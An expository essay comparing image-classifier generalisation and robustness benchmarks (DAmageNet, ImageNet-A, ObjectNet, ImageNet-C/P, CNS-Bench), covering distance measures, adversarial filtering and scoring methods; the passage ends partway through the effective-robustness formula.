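# Generalisation benchmarks and robustness benchmarks: telling missing data from over-sensitivity

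## The distinction and where it comes from

Generalisation benchmarks and robustness benchmarks both test machine-learning models, usually image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. A generalisation benchmark uses pictures unlike those the classifier was trained on, while a robustness benchmark, in the narrow sense of the term, uses pictures almost identical to ones it already gets right. A classifier may score low because its training data contained nothing like the test pictures, in which case more varied training pictures seem to be the remedy. It may also score low because it is over-sensitive to changes too small to matter, in which case more pictures may not help at all.

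Sizhe Chen, then a student at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, and colleagues drew the contrast in roughly these terms in *DAmageNet* (2019), which introduced a test set of the same name. They wanted to distinguish it from four test sets already in use: ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Their brief comparison conflates things that need separating, and separating them first requires a few basic concepts.

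### Classifiers, ImageNet and distributions

A modern image classifier is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer gives it labelled pictures and slightly adjusts the numbers to bring its answers closer to the labels. The trained network scores every class on a fixed list and predicts the one with the highest score.

ImageNet supplies the standard list of 1,000 classes, such as "salamander" and "pinwheel", with about 1,300 training images in each. Researchers test networks on a separate set of 50,000 validation images that are not used in training. The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the highest-scoring class is the correct label. Top-1 error is the remaining share. Top-5 accuracy counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the five highest-scoring classes. *Semantic-Based Adversarial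 Attack and Its Transferability* (Chen, 2020), a bachelor's thesis on the DAmageNet work, gives a top-5 error of 5.1% for humans and 3.57% for ResNet, the best network of 2015.

Scores like these leave little room for improvement. The AI Index (2021), Stanford University's annual survey of AI, found that performance was flattening on some of the largest vision benchmarks and took this as a sign that researchers needed harder ones. But ImageNet is still the common point of reference. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) uses it as the classification task for models ranging from AlexNet (2012) to recent ones such as DINOv3.

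ImageNet's validation images resemble its training images in subject, style and source, so a good score on them shows that a network can handle new pictures from a familiar distribution. A distribution is the population of inputs that a dataset comes from, including how often each kind of input occurs. For example, if nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, a network can do well by treating grass as a sign of cow. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, uses this example of a shortcut that fails outside the training distribution, such as when the cow is on a beach.

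Test inputs are out-of-distribution when they come from a different population than the training data. The label therefore depends on the training set, so a pencil sketch is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on photographs but not for one trained on both photographs and sketches. In *Beyond generalization*, Freiesleben and Grote (2023) describe a model for diagnosing diabetic eye disease that did as well as certified ophthalmologists in training. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because clinics had taken them in poor light.

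Adversarial examples are a different kind of trouble. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly and deliberately so that a model gets it wrong. Chen writes the task of making one as a search for a change δ to an image x such that

f(x) ≠ f(x + δ), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f(x) is the class the network predicts, ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change (for instance, the largest change to any pixel value), and ε is a limit that keeps the change small. The formula doesn't include the correct label, so we have to assume that the network was right about x and that no change within the limit could turn the object into something else. The second assumption is usually safe when ε is small. In Chen's illustration, a photograph of a salamander and its altered copy look much the same to a person, but several well-trained networks recognise the photograph and misclassify the copy.

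### What DAmageNet contains

Chen and colleagues published DAmageNet, a fixed set of adversarial images that anyone can run through any ImageNet classifier. Researchers compute most adversarial examples for a single experiment, against the network under study. Chen and colleagues computed theirs against one network, and the altered images also misled others.

Two different sets have carried the name. The December 2019 version has 96,020 images, which differ from their originals by an average of about 3.8 on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness, or about 1.5% of the range. Depending on the network, top-1 error was between 4.8% and 22.5% on the originals and between 81.8% and 100% on the altered copies. The lowest error on the copies is 59 percentage points above the highest error on the originals, so each network must have gone from right to wrong on at least 59% of the images.

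The original photographs in that version came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already been trained on them with the correct labels. A correct answer on a training image is weak evidence that a network can recognise the object. The networks may have partly memorised the originals, and the small changes may only have stopped that memorisation from helping.

The second version removes this doubt. *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* (2020), which Chen, He and colleagues (2022) later published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, describes 50,000 images made from the validation set. (One sentence in the paper still names the training set as the source, but Chen's thesis confirms that it was the validation set, and the number of images fits.) The average difference is larger, at 7.23, or nearly 3% of the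 range of pixel values. Chen measures the difference as a root mean square, which is the square root of the average squared change in pixel value over the image. Thirteen ordinary networks all had error rates above 85% on these images.

Chen and colleagues also tried the second version on networks with defences. The main defence is adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels to make it less sensitive to such changes. Five adversarially trained networks still had error rates above 70%. The error rate of a sixth defended network rose only slightly, from 32.2% on the original images to 35.4% on the altered ones.

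Error rates from the two versions are not comparable, because the original images are different and the changes in the second version are almost twice as large. Anyone who quotes a DAmageNet score should also give the number of images, especially because Chen's thesis calls the set of 50,000 "DAmageNet" and a set of 96,020 "DAmageNet2", the reverse of the order in which the two papers appeared.

### "Lack of data" and "over-sensitivity"

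*DAmageNet* (2019) compares its dataset with the other four in its survey of earlier datasets. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a standard network misclassified, and ObjectNet contains photographs of household objects against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. ImageNet-C adds noise, blur, weather effects and similar corruptions to ImageNet's own pictures, and ImageNet-P applies further small transformations to them. According to *DAmageNet*, these four are useful for testing generalisation, whereas DAmageNet tests robustness. It attributes low accuracy on the four to "lack of data", because their images differ from those in ImageNet, and low accuracy on DAmageNet to "over-sensitivity", because its images are very similar to their originals.

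The final version of the second paper, from October 2020, uses "poor generalization" instead of "lack of data". Chen's thesis also uses the new phrase. The rest of the contrast did not change.

This is a bigger retreat than it looks. "Lack of data" names a cause, a fault in the training set, and implies a remedy, adding pictures of the missing kind. "Poor generalization" puts the fault in the network and names no cause. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) traces the idea of generalisation back to statistics, where it described how well a model performs on inputs outside its training data. By that definition, the revised sentence means that networks do badly on unfamiliar pictures because they do badly on unfamiliar pictures, which is hard to dispute but explains very little. The change amounts to conceding that nobody had shown missing data to be the cause. The passage cites no experiment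 in which researchers supplied the missing pictures and the score recovered.

The term "over-sensitivity" also, to some extent, only redescribes the failure. If it means that a prediction changes when the correct answer does not, then every case where a network gets the original right and the altered copy wrong is over-sensitivity by definition. But DAmageNet allows a controlled comparison. The same network sees the same picture with and without a small change, and nothing else differs, so the change must have caused the error. A photograph in ImageNet-A has no matching original, so an error could come from the background, the angle, the lighting, an unusual specimen or a doubtful label. In 2019 over-sensitivity was better supported as an explanation than missing data, though it remained unclear why networks react so strongly to small changes and whether more data would fix the problem.

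### A claim about images and a claim about networks

The passage makes two claims, one about how far the test images lie from the network's training images and the other about why the network fails on them. The distance doesn't determine the cause, but the passage attributes failures to missing data when the images are different and to over-sensitivity when they are similar.

Distance depends only on the images and a named training set, so a researcher with a suitable measure of similarity can determine it without running a classifier. Chen and colleagues measured it for DAmageNet and got 3.8 and 7.23. The passage has no such figure for the other four tests, and two of them, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, fit poorly where it places them because they consist of altered copies of ImageNet pictures, as DAmageNet does. Perhaps heavy fog makes a photograph into a different picture and faint fog does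 not, but this has to be established for each kind of change at each strength, and the passage contains only a blanket assertion.

The cause of failure depends on the network as well as the images, and the sixth defended network shows why distance cannot settle it. It received the same 50,000 images as the others, at the same distance from the same originals, and its error rose by about three points where that of ordinary networks climbed above 85%. (A fixed set of images cannot show that it would withstand changes computed against it in particular.)

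Mistakes on unfamiliar images don't always point to missing data either. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that diagnosed pneumonia from X-rays partly by using irrelevant details, such as hooks at the edges of the images. Such a model is likely to make mistakes in another hospital, where the X-rays are, in the technical sense, out-of-distribution. But it may have had plenty of lungs to learn from and learned the hooks instead. X-rays from more hospitals may well have broken the link between hooks and pneumonia, so one could still blame a lack of data. But one can describe training data that would have prevented almost any mistake, and adversarial training applies the same idea to images like DAmageNet's. "Lack of data" is therefore a testable explanation only when someone says which data are missing and predicts what adding them would do.

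### Two words that researchers swap

The contrast is harder to use because other researchers do not keep to its vocabulary. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) discusses the same four test sets, ImageNet-A, ObjectNet, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P, as datasets for studying robustness, the label that Chen and colleagues had withheld from them. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk-management framework from the US standards institute that is now under revision, defines "robustness or generalizability" as a single property, the ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances".

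Swapping the two terms causes confusion. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) count resistance to adversarial attack as one aspect of generalisation and classify ImageNet-A and ImageNet-C as tests of robustness. They compared 48 networks with the same architecture but different training. Scores on most of the tests rose and fell together, but accuracy under attack was unrelated to most of the rest. A reader who knows only that a network is "robust", or that it "generalises", therefore cannot tell which of these tests it does well on.

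Freiesleben and Grote propose keeping "robustness" as a broad term. They treat it as relative, so one has to specify what should stay stable, under which changes, and how much variation is tolerable. Accuracy that holds up in a new hospital is then one kind of robustness, and a prediction that stays stable under a slight change to a single picture is another. The proposal is sound, but it produces long phrases, and the DAmageNet contrast needs two short terms.

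From here on, a generalisation benchmark is a test whose inputs differ from the training data, meant to show how well a model applies what it learned to new inputs. A robustness benchmark is a test whose inputs are nearly identical to inputs the model handles correctly. If a test image is a slightly changed version of another image, the original is its reference image. A test set is paired if every changed input comes with its reference, and unpaired if the references are missing. A model shows over-sensitivity when its prediction changes after an input change that leaves the correct answer the same. It shows the opposite fault, over-invariance, when its prediction stays the same after an input change that alters the correct answer.

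By these definitions, DAmageNet is a paired test set, and it is a robustness benchmark for networks that classify most of its original images correctly. ImageNet-A and ObjectNet consist of new photographs with no reference images. ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P have reference images, so which type of benchmark they are depends on how much they alter those images.

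## Deciding whether test images are different or nearly identical

Four questions decide whether a set of test images measures generalisation or robustness in the narrow sense. They are easiest to answer in this order:

1. Does each test image have a known reference image? If not, there is nothing for it to be nearly identical to. The set can only be a generalisation benchmark, and the next two questions do not arise.
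2. Is the difference from the reference small to a human eye? If it is large, the test image is in effect a new picture, even though it has a reference.
3. Does the correct label stay the same? If it changes, a network that keeps its old answer is wrong, and the set tests for over-invariance instead.
4. Compared with which training set is the image new? The answer can differ between two networks that take the same test.

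If the answer to each of the first three questions is yes, the set is a robustness benchmark for any network that classifies the references correctly. The fourth question matters most for sets without references, because they are useful only if their images are new to the network.

Whether a set is paired depends partly on record-keeping. DAmageNet's altered images have the same file names as the ImageNet originals, so anyone can match them up. If the file names were random, the same images would form an unpaired set.

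### Four measures of closeness

The second question is the hardest, because a difference can be small by one measure and huge by another. *DAmageNet* and its successor use the root mean square difference. For an original image x and an altered image x′, *Universal Adversarial Attack on Attention and the Resulting Dataset DAmageNet* defines it as

d(x, x′) = √( ‖x − x′‖² / N ).

Here ‖x − x′‖² is the sum of the squared changes, and N is the number of values in the image (height times width times three colour channels). The second version's average of 7.23 is small. The measure works reasonably well for most changes that don't move anything in the image.

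The root mean square difference fails badly when something moves. If a picture has vertical stripes one pixel wide, alternating between black (0) and white (255), shifting it one pixel to the right turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black. A person sees the same fine stripes in both pictures, but all N values have changed by 255, so the root mean square difference is 255, the largest possible and about 35 times DAmageNet's average.

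Widening the stripes reduces the difference only slowly. If each stripe is w pixels wide, the shift changes one column in every w, and the difference is 255/√w. This is about 128 for stripes of 4 pixels and about 64 for stripes of 16. The stripes would have to be more than 1,200 pixels wide to bring the difference down to 7.23, but the networks in the DAmageNet experiments take images only 224 pixels wide. Even a picture of that width with a single edge, black on the left and white on the right, gives a difference of 17. Photographs have softer edges and give lower values, but a cut-off based on this measure would still count many harmless shifts as large changes.

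The measure can also understate visible differences. Painting a white square of 6 by 6 pixels onto a black part of a 224 by 224 pixel image produces a difference of about 6.8, which is less than DAmageNet's average, although the square is easy to see. A faint haze over the whole picture can produce the same number as a bright spot in one corner.

The largest single-pixel change detects the bright spot, which scores 255. Attackers often cap this measure. In the experiments with the DAmageNet attack, no value could change by more than 25.5, a tenth of the range, and the attack stopped once the root mean square difference passed 7. But the largest change is also 255 for the shifted stripes, and for a single faulty pixel that hardly anyone would notice. Brightening the whole picture by 25 levels stays under the 25.5 cap, though most people would probably see the difference when comparing the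 two versions side by side.

The most direct method is to ask people, as Ghildyal and Liu (2022) did for shifted images in *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric*. They cut two patches of 256 by 256 pixels from each of 50 photographs, with the second shifted zero to nine pixels from the first. They showed the pairs side by side and asked whether the two images were the same. Thirty people who passed an attention check gave 1,500 answers. The share of "same" answers was 93.3% for identical pairs, 80.7% for a shift of one pixel, 56.0% for two, 26.7% for five and 10.0% for nine.

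A one-pixel shift is very hard to see in ordinary photographs, though not quite invisible. The participants also knew that some pairs might be shifted, which probably made them more alert. In a pilot study, people were confused when asked whether two images "looked the same", and many wondered whether to compare the objects. The answer can depend on how the question is understood, because most people can spot a nine-pixel shift when looking for one, but surely almost nobody would name a different object because of it. Researchers who rely on human judgement should say whether "the same" means that people can't see a difference or that they would name the same object.

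Human judgements are also expensive to collect, so researchers have built measures that use a neural network instead. The best known is LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity). *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) explains that LPIPS runs both images through a network, compares the network's internal responses layer by layer and combines the differences into one score. The score measures how close the images are in the network's feature space, the space of those internal responses. LPIPS matches human opinion better than pixel differences do. Ghildyal and Liu report an agreement score of 68.6 for LPIPS and 62.9 for plain pixel distance when the task is to pick which of two distorted images is more like a reference.

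Small shifts affect LPIPS too. Ghildyal and Liu shifted the two distorted images by one pixel and counted how often this changed which one a measure rated closer to the reference. The rating changed in 2.8% of cases with LPIPS and 3.6% with pixel distance. On images only 64 pixels wide, where one pixel is a larger step, the rates were 6.8% and 12.3%. *An Unsupervised Information-Theoretic Perceptual Quality Metric* (2020) reports a similar test on small images, with the reference shifted. The scores of two traditional measures fell by almost 12 points after a one-pixel shift and by 18 after a two-pixel shift. At two pixels, LPIPS scores fell by 3 or 7 points, depending on the version, and the score of a measure trained on neighbouring video frames fell by less than one. The weakness can largely be fixed. Ghildyal and Liu cut the rate in their own test to 0.7% by redesigning the network inside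 LPIPS.

A more serious problem is that using LPIPS to judge test images can be circular. LPIPS often uses a network trained to classify images, and robustness benchmarks test whether such networks are over-sensitive to small changes. If they are, LPIPS may be too. The DAmageNet attack works by disturbing a network's attention heat map, which shows which pixels count towards its answer. In the salamander example, the two photographs look alike but their heat maps are very different. A measure based on a similar network could easily rate the photographs as far apart, which would lead us to mistake over-sensitivity for novelty. *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* treats it as an open question whether these measures withstand imperceptible adversarial changes.

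No single measure suits every kind of change. Pixel measures suit noise and adversarial changes, where nothing in the image moves, but human judgement is a better guide for shifts, rotations and changes of scale. Ghildyal and Liu cite an experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which a one-pixel shift changed a classifier's top answer on 30% of 1,000 validation images. A cut-off on pixel differences would treat many of those shifted images as new, and so count the failures as poor generalisation rather than over-sensitivity.

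### Sorting the ImageNet test sets

Distance is one way to sort test sets, and another is to ask whether anyone altered the images. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, used the second when they tested 204 ImageNet networks under 213 conditions. They call a shift synthetic if someone modified existing images to test robustness. This covers noise and blur, adversarial examples, and style transfer, which gives a photograph the look of an artwork. A shift is natural if the images are unmodified, and they divide natural shifts into three kinds:

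- Consistency shifts are small changes between neighbouring frames of a video.
- Dataset shifts come from collecting new images in a different way.
- Adversarially filtered shifts come from keeping only images that a particular model gets wrong.

Whether a shift is natural or synthetic is a poor guide to how different the images are. Synthetic shifts include both adversarial changes of at most half a brightness level out of 255 and style transfer, which changes the whole surface of the picture. The table therefore adds distance as a second axis. It also includes two sets that the DAmageNet papers do not discuss, ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions of objects) and ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white drawings).

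| | Unmodified images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Near a reference image | Neighbouring video frames (consistency shift) | DAmageNet, ImageNet-P, mild levels of ImageNet-C (synthetic shifts) |
| Far from a reference image, or without one | ObjectNet, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch (dataset shifts); ImageNet-A (adversarially filtered shift) | Severe levels of ImageNet-C, style transfer (synthetic shifts) |

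DAmageNet's contrast between "different" and "very similar" images matches the division between the two rows. The passage places all four competing datasets in the lower row. Given how researchers built each set, this is right for ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, partly right for ImageNet-C and wrong for ImageNet-P, though ImageNet-A also has a peculiarity of its own.

### Sets of new images

Photographs posted online tend to show a chair upright, from a usual angle and in a room where chairs belong, so a network can learn the setting along with the object. To avoid this, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to photograph household objects in their own homes. The instructions specified one of four rooms, one of three viewpoints and one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. An animated box on the phone screen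 showed how to turn the object. Workers never saw an example photograph, because it might have led them to choose a typical object.

In all, 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the researchers kept 50,000. In 23% of the images, workers who didn't have the right object had photographed a screen instead. ObjectNet shares 113 of its 313 classes with ImageNet. On these shared classes, the performance of six ImageNet-trained networks released between 2012 and 2018 fell by 40–45%.

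*ObjectNet* attributes this drop to the random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, argues that a fair test of recognition would have shown the networks a single object cut out of the scene, rather than a whole scene containing several objects. The objection has some force, since people can disagree about the correct label for a cluttered scene. But Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for problems with the labels. ObjectNet has no reference images, but it records the room, viewpoint and requested rotation for every photograph. Researchers can therefore compare groups of photographs that differ in one of these respects, though this is a weaker test than comparing a picture with its own reference.

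ImageNet-R differs from ImageNet in a more obvious way. ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings, etc.", but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected renditions such as drawings and paintings instead. They searched mainly on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, for class names combined with words such as "cartoon", "origami", "embroidery" and "tattoo". Paid annotators picked out the pictures that showed the object, and graduate students checked them again. The dataset has 30,000 images in 200 classes. The researchers chose the classes partly by how easy it was to find renditions, which favoured classes such as strawberries over ones such as radiators.

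Wang, Ge and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019). They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, took the first 100 black-and-white results and deleted the wrong ones by hand. They aimed for 50 images per class and, where too few were left, added flipped and rotated copies, so a small part of the set is altered images. ImageNet-R later included the line drawings without the mirrored duplicates, so a network that does well on both sets has passed two partly overlapping tests.

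Wang and colleagues also explained that their set differed from altered copies of ImageNet's validation images because they had collected the sketches independently of those images. They made this distinction in May 2019, seven months before *DAmageNet* grouped altered copies with independently collected images.

The instruction to ImageNet's annotators also helps with the fourth question, because it makes paintings and drawings mostly new to a network trained on ImageNet alone. *The Many Faces of Robustness* points out that some classes, such as "triceratops", are exceptions and already contain many renditions. Such images are less likely to be new to a network trained first on a billion Instagram pictures, because people post drawings and cartoons on Instagram. With training sets gathered from the whole web, the question is hard enough to need its own experiments.

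Sometimes test images get into the training data. *ObjectNet* mentions that a popular set of bird photographs turned out to overlap with ImageNet, which put some published results in doubt. Barbu and colleagues therefore added a one-pixel red border around each of their images. Users have to remove the border before testing, and anyone who finds a bordered image in a training set can tell that it came from ObjectNet.

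### Sets of altered images

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) introduced ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation images, including random noise, several kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, changes of brightness and contrast, and JPEG compression. Each corruption has five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every image, or 3.75 million pictures. Even at the same level, the corruptions vary a little from image to image, so the fog pattern, for example, is different in each picture.

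ImageNet-P uses gentler changes and arranges them in sequences. A noise sequence starts with the clean validation image, and each later frame is that same image with a little noise added. In most other sequences, each frame is made by slightly changing the one before. For example, the picture may slide from right to left one pixel at a time, or slowly rotate, brighten or change size.

DAmageNet also starts from ImageNet pictures, but an algorithm tailors the changes to a particular network. Chen and colleagues used VGG19, a network from 2014, for the 2020 version. The algorithm computes VGG19's attention heat map for the correct class and finds pixel changes that would both weaken it relative to the map for the runner-up class and make the prediction worse. It changes the pixels slightly in that direction, then repeats the procedure on the result until the root mean square difference passes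 7, which took about ten rounds in the experiments. The dataset's average of 7.23 is consistent with this stopping rule. The rule keeps the changes numerically small, but it doesn't show whether a difference of about 7 also looks small to a person.

All three sets therefore have known references. *DAmageNet* itself correctly describes ImageNet-C as produced from ImageNet's validation images, in the same survey that groups it with sets of new photographs. (It gives the size of ImageNet-C as 50,000, which is the size of just one of the 75 versions.)

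The mistake is clearer with ImageNet-P. Its changes are small, the object stays the same, and the reference image is available, so it passes the first three questions, as DAmageNet does. Networks are also over-sensitive to its changes. In sequences that slowly change the size of the picture, the top answer from the network ResNet-18 had a 15.6% chance of changing from one frame to the next.

The choice of reference image matters, however, because small steps add up. Neighbouring frames are always close, but after nine one-pixel steps the sliding picture is nine pixels away from the clean image. At that distance, 90% of answers in Ghildyal and Liu's study were "different". Comparing neighbouring frames is therefore a stricter test of over-sensitivity than comparing the first frame with the last.

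ImageNet-C is misplaced only in part, because its five levels span much of the range between a near copy and a different picture.

### A boundary or a scale?

If a little fog leaves a picture nearly identical to the original and a lot of fog makes it a different picture, there should be some amount of fog at which it becomes different. Five severity levels are too coarse to find that amount. The levels are also not comparable across corruptions, since fog tends to hide an object more than a brightness change at the same level does.

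Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) built *CNS-Bench*, a test in which the change to an image grows gradually. They use a diffusion model, a program that generates pictures from text, and first tune it to produce pictures that resemble ImageNet's. For each class and each kind of change, they then train a small add-on that makes the model apply that change, such as heavy snow. A number s sets the strength of the change. At s = 0 the model produces the plain picture, and as s rises the snow gets heavier. The add-on is inactive during the first quarter of the generation steps, when the model settles the layout, so the object stays roughly where it was.

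The benchmark has 14 such changes. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are kinds of weather or haze, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. It covers 100 ImageNet classes with 192,168 pictures at six strengths, including zero. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on it.

Strong changes can destroy the object, so the researchers removed such pictures with an automatic filter that compares each picture with its unshifted version and with a description of the class. They avoided networks trained on ImageNet so that the filter would not share the weaknesses of the classifiers under test, which is a sensible way to address the circularity that affects LPIPS. On pictures that people had labelled, the filter caught 88% of those that no longer showed the right class and wrongly removed 12% of the others. In a user study of the finished set, about 1% of the pictures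 still showed the wrong thing.

For each picture and classifier, Dünkel and colleagues record the failure point:

s* = the smallest s for which f(X(s)) ≠ c.

Here X(s) is the picture at strength s, f is the classifier and c is the correct class. Failure points do not cluster at the same strength for all classifiers, although one might expect most of them to if there were a natural boundary between near and far. With snow, the number of failures rises gradually. With the cartoon style, most failures come suddenly at around s = 1.5, perhaps because ImageNet has a class called "comic book" and the classifiers predict that class instead. With the painting style, the DeiT3 network fails gradually, while ConvNeXt fails abruptly at s = 1.5.

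The ranking of networks can change with the strength of the painting style. ViT, a standard vision transformer, does better than the other networks in the comparison at low strengths and worse at high strengths. An average over all strengths would hide this. Two researchers who test the same networks on "paintings" could therefore correctly name different networks as the best if one used faint brushwork and the other used heavy brushwork.

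Closeness is therefore best treated as a scale, with a chosen cut-off separating the two kinds of benchmark. The cut-off should be based on human judgement and fixed before any network is tested. If it were instead the point at which a network fails, it would depend on the network, and no network could ever count as over-sensitive, because every failure would fall outside "nearly identical". Researchers can then report results on both sides of the cut-off, or report accuracy at every strength, as Dünkel and colleagues recommend.

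Generated pictures have drawbacks as references. In a check on 100 classes, a standard ImageNet network, ResNet-50, classified only 74% of the unshifted pictures correctly, so it was already wrong on many pictures before any shift was applied. Dünkel and colleagues also admit that the add-on may change more than the intended feature, because of biases in the generator's training data. If snow tends to appear with mountains in that data, for example, raising s could add mountains too. CNS-Bench is good evidence that failure comes in degrees, but weaker evidence about what causes an individual failure.

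### Why ImageNet-A fits neither kind

ImageNet-A belongs with the generalisation benchmarks because its photographs are unmodified and have no reference images. But the photographs were chosen because a network misclassified them, not because they differ from ImageNet's.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, started with 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, leaving out close relatives such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist (a site for nature observations), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo. Two versions of ResNet-50 then classified ten crops of each photograph. The researchers discarded a photograph if either version got even one crop right or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. To keep the errors varied, they allowed each confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, at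 most 15 times. Finally, they picked 7,500 clear, correctly labelled photographs by hand.

This procedure, adversarial filtering, resembles an adversarial attack in that a particular network's mistakes determine what ends up in the test. An attacker searches among small changes to one picture for a change that makes the network misclassify it, while Hendrycks and colleagues searched among thousands of ordinary photographs for ones the network misclassified.

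The filtering clearly affects the scores. Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNet-A against accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images of the same classes, and the curve has a "knee", or bend, at ResNet-50. Networks weaker than ResNet-50 score close to chance, which is 0.5% with 200 classes. Among networks with high ImageNet accuracy, each additional percentage point on ImageNet comes with at least 8 more points on ImageNet-A. The curves for the dataset shifts have no such knee. Early networks lose less accuracy on those shifts, and later ones make up the loss slowly.

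A made-up example shows how filtering alone can produce such a steep slope. ResNet-50 classifies 900 out of 1,000 photographs correctly, and the test keeps only the other 100, so ResNet-50 scores zero on it. A slightly better network gets the same 900 right and 10 of the others. Its accuracy on all the photographs is 91%, one point higher, but it scores 10% on the test. Each point of ordinary improvement adds ten points on the filtered test, even though the network has learned nothing special about difficult photographs. A weaker network that gets 850 of the 900 right and none of the others also scores zero, so the test can't be used to distinguish it from ResNet-50.

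The example assumes that networks largely share their mistakes. If they did not, even a weak network would get many of the 100 right. Networks do seem to share many mistakes, since DenseNet-121, which has a different design and played no part in the filtering, scored only about 2% on ImageNet-A. ImageNet-A also differs from the example because its photographs come from different websites than ImageNet's test images and were selected by hand. Filtering may not explain the whole slope, but a steep rise on ImageNet-A is poor evidence of a breakthrough in generalisation.

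The same thing has happened with text. Taori and colleagues cite Swag, a test of common-sense reasoning that was filtered against existing models. When it appeared, the best model scored 59% and a human expert scored 85%. Two months later, a new language model, BERT, scored 86%, so the filtering had made the test hard for the earlier models but not for BERT.

The photographs that survive the filter are also hard for several reasons. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* compares them with ImageNet's and finds that the object is often smaller and the background more cluttered or unusual, as when a stingray is lying on the shore. To test whether the background was causing errors, the researchers used a second network to propose 20 regions that might contain an object. They then ran the classifier EfficientNet-B7 on each region separately and took its most confident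 answers. Its accuracy rose from 38.1% to 45.7%.

This is hard to explain by a lack of data. EfficientNet-B7 had received no additional training, so it must already have been able to recognise the objects in the photographs it classified correctly only after cropping, but it could not find them in the full scene. Cropping may have helped by making the photographs more like ImageNet's, with a large object in the middle, and training on more cluttered scenes might have had the same effect. In that case, the missing data would be pictures of cluttered scenes, and more pictures of stingrays in the sea would not help.

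Some of the failures resemble over-sensitivity. *Natural Adversarial Examples* describes a series of frames of a swimming alligator in which the network's answer changes between unrelated classes, including cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. Using neighbouring frames as references would make this a robustness test. But ImageNet-A contains single photographs, so someone with only the dataset cannot tell which errors would disappear if the photograph were taken at a slightly different moment or from a slightly different angle.

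For these reasons, ImageNet-A needs its own label. It is useful for finding weaknesses that many networks share and for comparing networks well above ResNet-50, but it is a poor guide to how often a network will fail on new photographs. For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 pictures. A basic filter left 8,925, and an algorithm shortlisted 1,452 of those. They then picked 80 by hand, though they could have chosen hundreds more. A network that gets all 80 wrong may still recognise dragonflies in most new photographs.

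## Choosing a score that fits the kind of test

Plain accuracy gives every error the same weight, whether it occurs on an unfamiliar photograph or an altered copy of a familiar one.

An invented example shows how much this hides. A network gets 800 of 1,000 original images right. Someone then changes every image slightly, without changing its correct label. The network now gets 90 of the 800 wrong and 30 of the other 200 right.

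| | Right after the change | Wrong after the change | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 710 | 90 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 30 | 170 | 200 |
| Total | 740 | 260 | 1,000 |

Accuracy falls from 80% to 74%, but 120 of the 1,000 images (12%) changed, 90 from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right. Accuracy reflects only the difference between these losses and gains, so 60 losses and no gains would have produced the same fall, as would 260 losses and 200 gains. Someone who knows only the two accuracies can conclude only that between 6% and 46% of the images changed.

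A network could get the same two accuracies on a test without altered copies, scoring 80% on ImageNet's validation images and 74% on 1,000 new photographs of dimly lit kitchens. No image would appear in both tests, so there would be no losses or gains to count. The right score therefore depends on whether the test has reference images. Without them, researchers can only compare overall accuracies, and it is hard to decide what accuracy to expect.

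### Scores for unpaired tests

The simplest score is the accuracy gap, acc₁(f) − acc₂(f), where acc₁(f) is the accuracy of network f on the standard test and acc₂(f) is its accuracy on the shifted test. Taori and colleagues illustrate it with two hypothetical models. Model A falls from 80% to 75%, and model B falls from 90% to 76%. B scores one point higher on the shifted test, but it loses 14 points while A loses 5, so they call A more robust.

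Ranking models only by their accuracy on a shifted test is a common mistake. Taori and colleagues found that researchers typically present a higher score on such a test as proof of robustness, though in many cases the model had simply improved on the standard test too.

The gap is a crude correction, however. A fall from 95% to 90% doubles the number of errors, while a fall from 55% to 50% adds only a ninth, and both count as 5 points. Ordinary networks also tend to have different gaps at different levels of accuracy. Effective robustness deals with this by comparing a network's shifted accuracy with what is normal for a network of its standard accuracy:

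ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f)).

The baseline β(x) is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary network with standard accuracy x. Taori and colleagues estimated it from 78 networks that had no special robustness training and had learned only from ImageNet's 1,000-class training set. They rescaled both accuracies of each network, fitted a straight line through the points and converted the line back into accuracies. Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, write the result as

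β(x) = expit(w · logit(x) + b), where logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)).

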